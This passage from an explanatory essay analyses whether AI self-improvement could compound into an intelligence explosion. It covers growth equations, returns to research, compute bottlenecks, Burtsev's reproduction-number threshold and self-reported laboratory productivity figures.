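Smaller systems would make the test affordable. Ren and colleagues estimated that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would cost $45. At that price, 16 runs for each of two improvers would cost $1,440, and 64 runs each would cost $5,760. The starting program should be one that works reasonably well, such as the mini-swe-agent harness, so that a single obvious repair does not determine the result.

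An experimenter could follow the recursion further by taking the agents from four points in one long run and having each improve the same starting agent 16 times. This would produce 64 agents to compare. Their task scores would again be a poor guide to their skill as improvers, so each would have to do five improvement runs of its own. Those 320 runs and the original 64 would cost about $17,000 in total. If agents from later in the long run consistently produced better improvers, this would be the first direct evidence of gains that continue along a sequence.

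## When improvements compound and when they fade

A program can keep getting better at improving itself and still gain less each time. People who describe self-improvement as a runaway process may mean that it never ends, that it speeds up, or that the program's ability becomes infinite in a finite time. These claims need different evidence, and the last can't be literally true of any machine.

### Three ways for gains to add up

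Suppose a program's first improvement adds 10 points to its score, on a scale with no maximum. The total then depends on how later gains compare with the first.

| Size of each new gain | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the last | 19.98 | 20.00 | 20 |
| 10/n in round n | 29 | 52 | None |
| Same as the last | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.2 times the last | 260 | 4.1 billion | None |

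The gains in the first two rows shrink towards zero, but the total in the second row still grows without limit. It grows so slowly that it would take about 110 billion rounds to reach 260. Improvement can therefore continue forever but be too slow to be useful.

The table counts rounds, but rounds can take different lengths of time. Suppose every gain is 10 points, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Any number of rounds then fits into two years, and the score becomes infinite at the end of the second year. The program would have to find, test and install an improvement in one minute in the 20th round, and in about two millionths of a second in the 45th.

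### One equation, three kinds of growth

A simple equation covers most of these cases:

dI/dt = c·Iᵏ

Here I is a measure of the system's ability, dI/dt is how fast it rises, c sets the overall pace, and k determines how strongly current ability affects further progress. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year.

| k | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
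| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Never |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 9.3 | Year 100 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | – | Year 10 |

When k is 0.5, ability rises by more points each year but by a smaller percentage, so whether growth is speeding up depends on which one is measured. Economists usually use the percentage. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a falling percentage rate "fizzling out", although such growth never stops. When k is 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the percentage rises, and ability reaches infinity after 1/((k − 1)c) years.

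The rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by less than 6% over the first ten years, so it would be hard to tell from a chart of past progress which side of the threshold a system was on.

A predicted infinity means that the equation has stopped describing the machine. The equation assumes that k stays the same at every level of ability and that each gain takes effect at once. At least one of these assumptions must fail before the predicted date, if only because computation has physical limits. The equation can't show whether that will happen shortly before the date or years earlier.

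Growth can also speed up forever without becoming infinite, for example if the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of ability. Evidence of acceleration is therefore not yet evidence for the third claim.

### Solomonoff's infinity point and Chalmers's premise

Good had asserted that machines designing machines would lead to an explosion, without saying how quickly design would get harder. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff supplied assumptions from which an explosion would follow. Machines as able as computer scientists join the research community, society spends a fixed sum on them each year, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a proportionally faster rate. If C is the size of the community, x is the computing that a dollar buys, R is the yearly spending and a is a constant, these assumptions become:

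- dC/dt = R·x
- (dx/dt)/x = a·C

Together, the equations imply that the community grows at a speed roughly proportional to the square of its size, which is the case k = 2. Its size then becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". This result depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the percentage rate of progress, however much they have already discovered.

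The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise more generally in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

The thesis gives opponents a specific premise to dispute. But it is about generations, not years, so progress could still slow if each generation took longer to build than the last.

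### Yudkowsky and Hanson on EURISKO

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own ways of thinking would probably either stall or improve explosively. He thought progress would be steady only if diminishing returns fell within a narrow range. Hanson expected progress to come from many groups sharing many small innovations, so he thought a single project was unlikely to outgrow all the others.

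The growth equation partly supports Yudkowsky, since growth is steadily exponential only when k is exactly 1. But other values of k can give less extreme results than stalling or exploding. With k at 0.5, ability quadruples in 20 years and keeps rising. With k at 1.1, growth looks almost exponential for decades.

Both men used EURISKO as evidence. Yudkowsky thought it had run out of useful changes because its heuristics lacked the deeper insight people use to decide where to search, and that a system with that insight might not stall. Hanson favoured Lenat's own conclusion that such programs needed far more knowledge. Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply that knowledge by having people write down a large body of common sense. If this explanation is right, a clever way of learning can't replace a great deal of accumulated work.

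Lenat's records are too incomplete to settle the matter, but today's coding agents offer some indirect evidence. They have far more knowledge than EURISKO had, yet the agent that Ren and colleagues traced made about four-fifths of its gain in its first update. Evidently, a narrow search can use up the easy changes even when the system has more knowledge.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. A robot with a fixed reach quickly clears the lower branches and then can't pick any more. Its early harvest shows how many apples were within reach, but not whether its reach can increase.

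### If research gets harder, can progress still accelerate?

Human research provides a longer record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling in many fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Economists express this with a version of the growth equation:

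dA/dt = δ·Rᶫ·A¹⁻ᵝ, with ᶫ standing for λ and ᵝ for β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as technology improves. If R stays fixed and β is positive, the percentage growth rate of A falls.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they run. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The exponent k then equals 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the return to research, which is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

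Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. Over 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is a return of nearly five doublings in density for each doubling of researchers. Results can therefore grow faster than research effort even as ideas become much harder to find, though this was not a self-improving loop, because denser chips don't do research by themselves.

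### Estimates for AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the supply of computers stayed fixed. A company could use the computers that had trained such a system to run many copies of it, perhaps equivalent to millions of excellent researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guess that the extra researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

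That would be a large jump, but progress could still slow afterwards. To see whether it would keep accelerating, Eth and Davidson compared past gains in software efficiency with the growth in research effort. They estimated the return at between 1 and 4. They also cite a survey of algorithms outside AI, in which nearly half of the types examined had barely improved in efficiency over several decades.

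In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects other estimates and adds his own. The last column of the table shows how each doubling of total research would change the percentage growth rate if AI systems did all the work.

| What the researchers measured | Central return | Range | Effect on growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Up 85% |
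| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Up 20% |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Up 15% |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Up 5% |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Down 11% |

Four of the five ranges include 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same threshold. The results also depend on what counts as effort. Tadepalli counts staff, whose numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing used for experiments. They assume that both effort and efficiency triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1.

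Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time. Even the larger of these jumps is far from unlimited growth.

### More researchers or better ones?

These models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and separates progress in efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can already do, from progress in capability, meaning the share of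 research tasks that AI can do.

Acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same amount of computing has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures capability with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with an assumption about how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computing. He gets a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

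He then ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs within plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

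### Could computing for experiments hold research back?

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, examines whether that second need could limit progress. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing.

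Suppose researchers and computing are equally important, and the number of researchers rises 100-fold while computing stays fixed. If σ is 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, however many more researchers are added. If σ is below 1, self-improvement can produce an explosion only if progress makes further ideas easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

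Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing can substitute for staff, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The higher σ is, the more a laboratory should shift from staff to computing as computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries. Using this relationship, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that computing is not a bottleneck.

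Their second version accounts for model size. An experiment on a larger model needs more computing power, so a laboratory can own far more chips and still run no more experiments at the scale of its best models. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make computing power a severe bottleneck.

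Both results come from only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had little data on computing for research, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing for training. This assumption especially weakens the second version because it keeps the number of large experiments constant for every company and year. The data therefore can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

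Researchers may also be able to get around the limit. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Whitfill and Wu consider whether researchers could learn more from small experiments by choosing and designing them better. Both approaches will help less if small experiments stop predicting what works in large models.

### A threshold for self-improvement

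Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats an improvement somewhat like an infection that may cause others. He defines a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

R no longer stands for research effort here, and σ also has a new meaning. The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment in the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder.

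For example, suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, so the improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the gain survived, R would be 0.75 and the effects would fade. A laboratory could therefore raise R above 1 by getting good ideas into its next model more reliably, without making its present model any cleverer.

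In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change R, because they also use up the easy ideas faster. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification, and a system just above the threshold may show little acceleration at first.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements compound. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to benefit the next round of research, a small advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold in six months, or 2.25-fold in a year. A fixed delay also prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date, because researchers in each cycle can use only the finite gains from earlier cycles.

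R can also fall again. Burtsev considers a type of AI with a fixed frontier, meaning the best performance its general approach allows. As systems improve, a larger fraction of gains survives, but further progress also becomes harder. The table uses his example with a recursive gain of 3.

| Progress towards the frontier | Fraction of gains surviving | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.99 |
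| 20% | 88% | 1.06 |
| 30% | 95% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.74 |
| 80% | Nearly 100% | 0.30 |

Gains amplify only while the simulated system is between about 10% and 30% of the way to the frontier. Even so, the system gets 80% of the way there in 25 years with feedback, compared with 96 years without it. With a recursive gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but feedback still cuts the 96 years to 74. A new approach to AI could move the frontier outward and start another period of amplification.

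Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the model. He doesn't claim that anyone has measured them, so the years are not forecasts.

His model also gives some support to Hanson's emphasis on shared innovation. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, so neither can sustain amplification alone. If each improvement also leads to 0.5 improvements on average at the other laboratory, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold. Measuring improvement within only one laboratory could therefore miss amplification across both.

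### Is the present loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now accelerate with no growth in staff or computing. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they take to be 1;
- the increase in research effort from a one-point rise in AI capability;
- the number of points that capability rises when algorithms become more efficient, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of growth on a natural logarithmic scale.

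The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff judged that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, well below the threshold.

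This suggests that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value lower still. But they also think the effect of each point is increasing, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest one. Tadepalli's result concerns a later stage, when AI systems have taken over more of the work, so the loop could be too weak now and still cross the threshold as automation continues.

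A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. If the product stayed at 0.56, each 1% improvement would lead to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and computing kept growing as before, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its speed without feedback. So even a lasting twofold speed-up would not show that AI progress had become self-sustaining.

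Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop above the threshold could stop. AI might improve one part of training and leave another unchanged. If two steps each take 50 hours, making the first infinitely fast only halves the total. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming equally good at other work.

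Better AI can bring in revenue that pays for more computers and data, which lead to better AI. This economic loop is slower than one within software, but it could keep the software loop going by relieving shortages that would otherwise stop it.

In a note co-written by Cunningham, METR (2026) calls the calibration a loose first draft. METR lists several ways an acceleration might fade but finds none of the evidence overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

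### What the laboratories have measured

AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to propose code, is one of the clearest examples of an AI system improving the training of the models it uses. Novikov and colleagues report that it made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. The total saving was small because the calculation was only one part of training.

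If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, a 1% saving equals about three days of normal progress. It would help accelerate progress only if it helped the researchers, or the next version of AlphaEvolve, find further savings. Google DeepMind measured the saving itself but has not shown that it led to others. Similarly, AIDE², discussed earlier, improved a research agent but did not establish that later agents were better at improving other agents.

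Other laboratory figures describe how much work AI does. All of those in the table are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
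| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running AI for internal coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on AI by the median researcher | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August |

The code and decision figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as Cunningham and colleagues report them. The spending figures are approximate readings from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

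These figures are strong evidence that AI now does a substantial amount of work in these laboratories, but much weaker evidence of recursive gain. Spending and computing are inputs, and a researcher may spend $600 a day on work that adds little. More lines of code may bring more features, more experiments or just longer programs. For the 26% figure, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Tadepalli notes that the company's catalogue of 378 kinds of research task would be useful for measuring capability, but that the company has published only overall shares.

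Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each input matters in proportion to its cost, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), about 1.6. Doubling effort would require staff to become eight times as productive. A single doubling would not keep progress at twice its old speed. Effort would have to keep growing faster than before, because the extra research would use up easy ideas sooner.

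People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup when they assess their own productivity, so a survey can't replace a trial. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's productivity.

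A trial could test the least well-supported number in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index. A laboratory could randomly assign the two models to similar research teams with equal computing budgets and compare how much each team improved the next system. If the newer model raised research output by at least 15%, the loop would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration at that stage.
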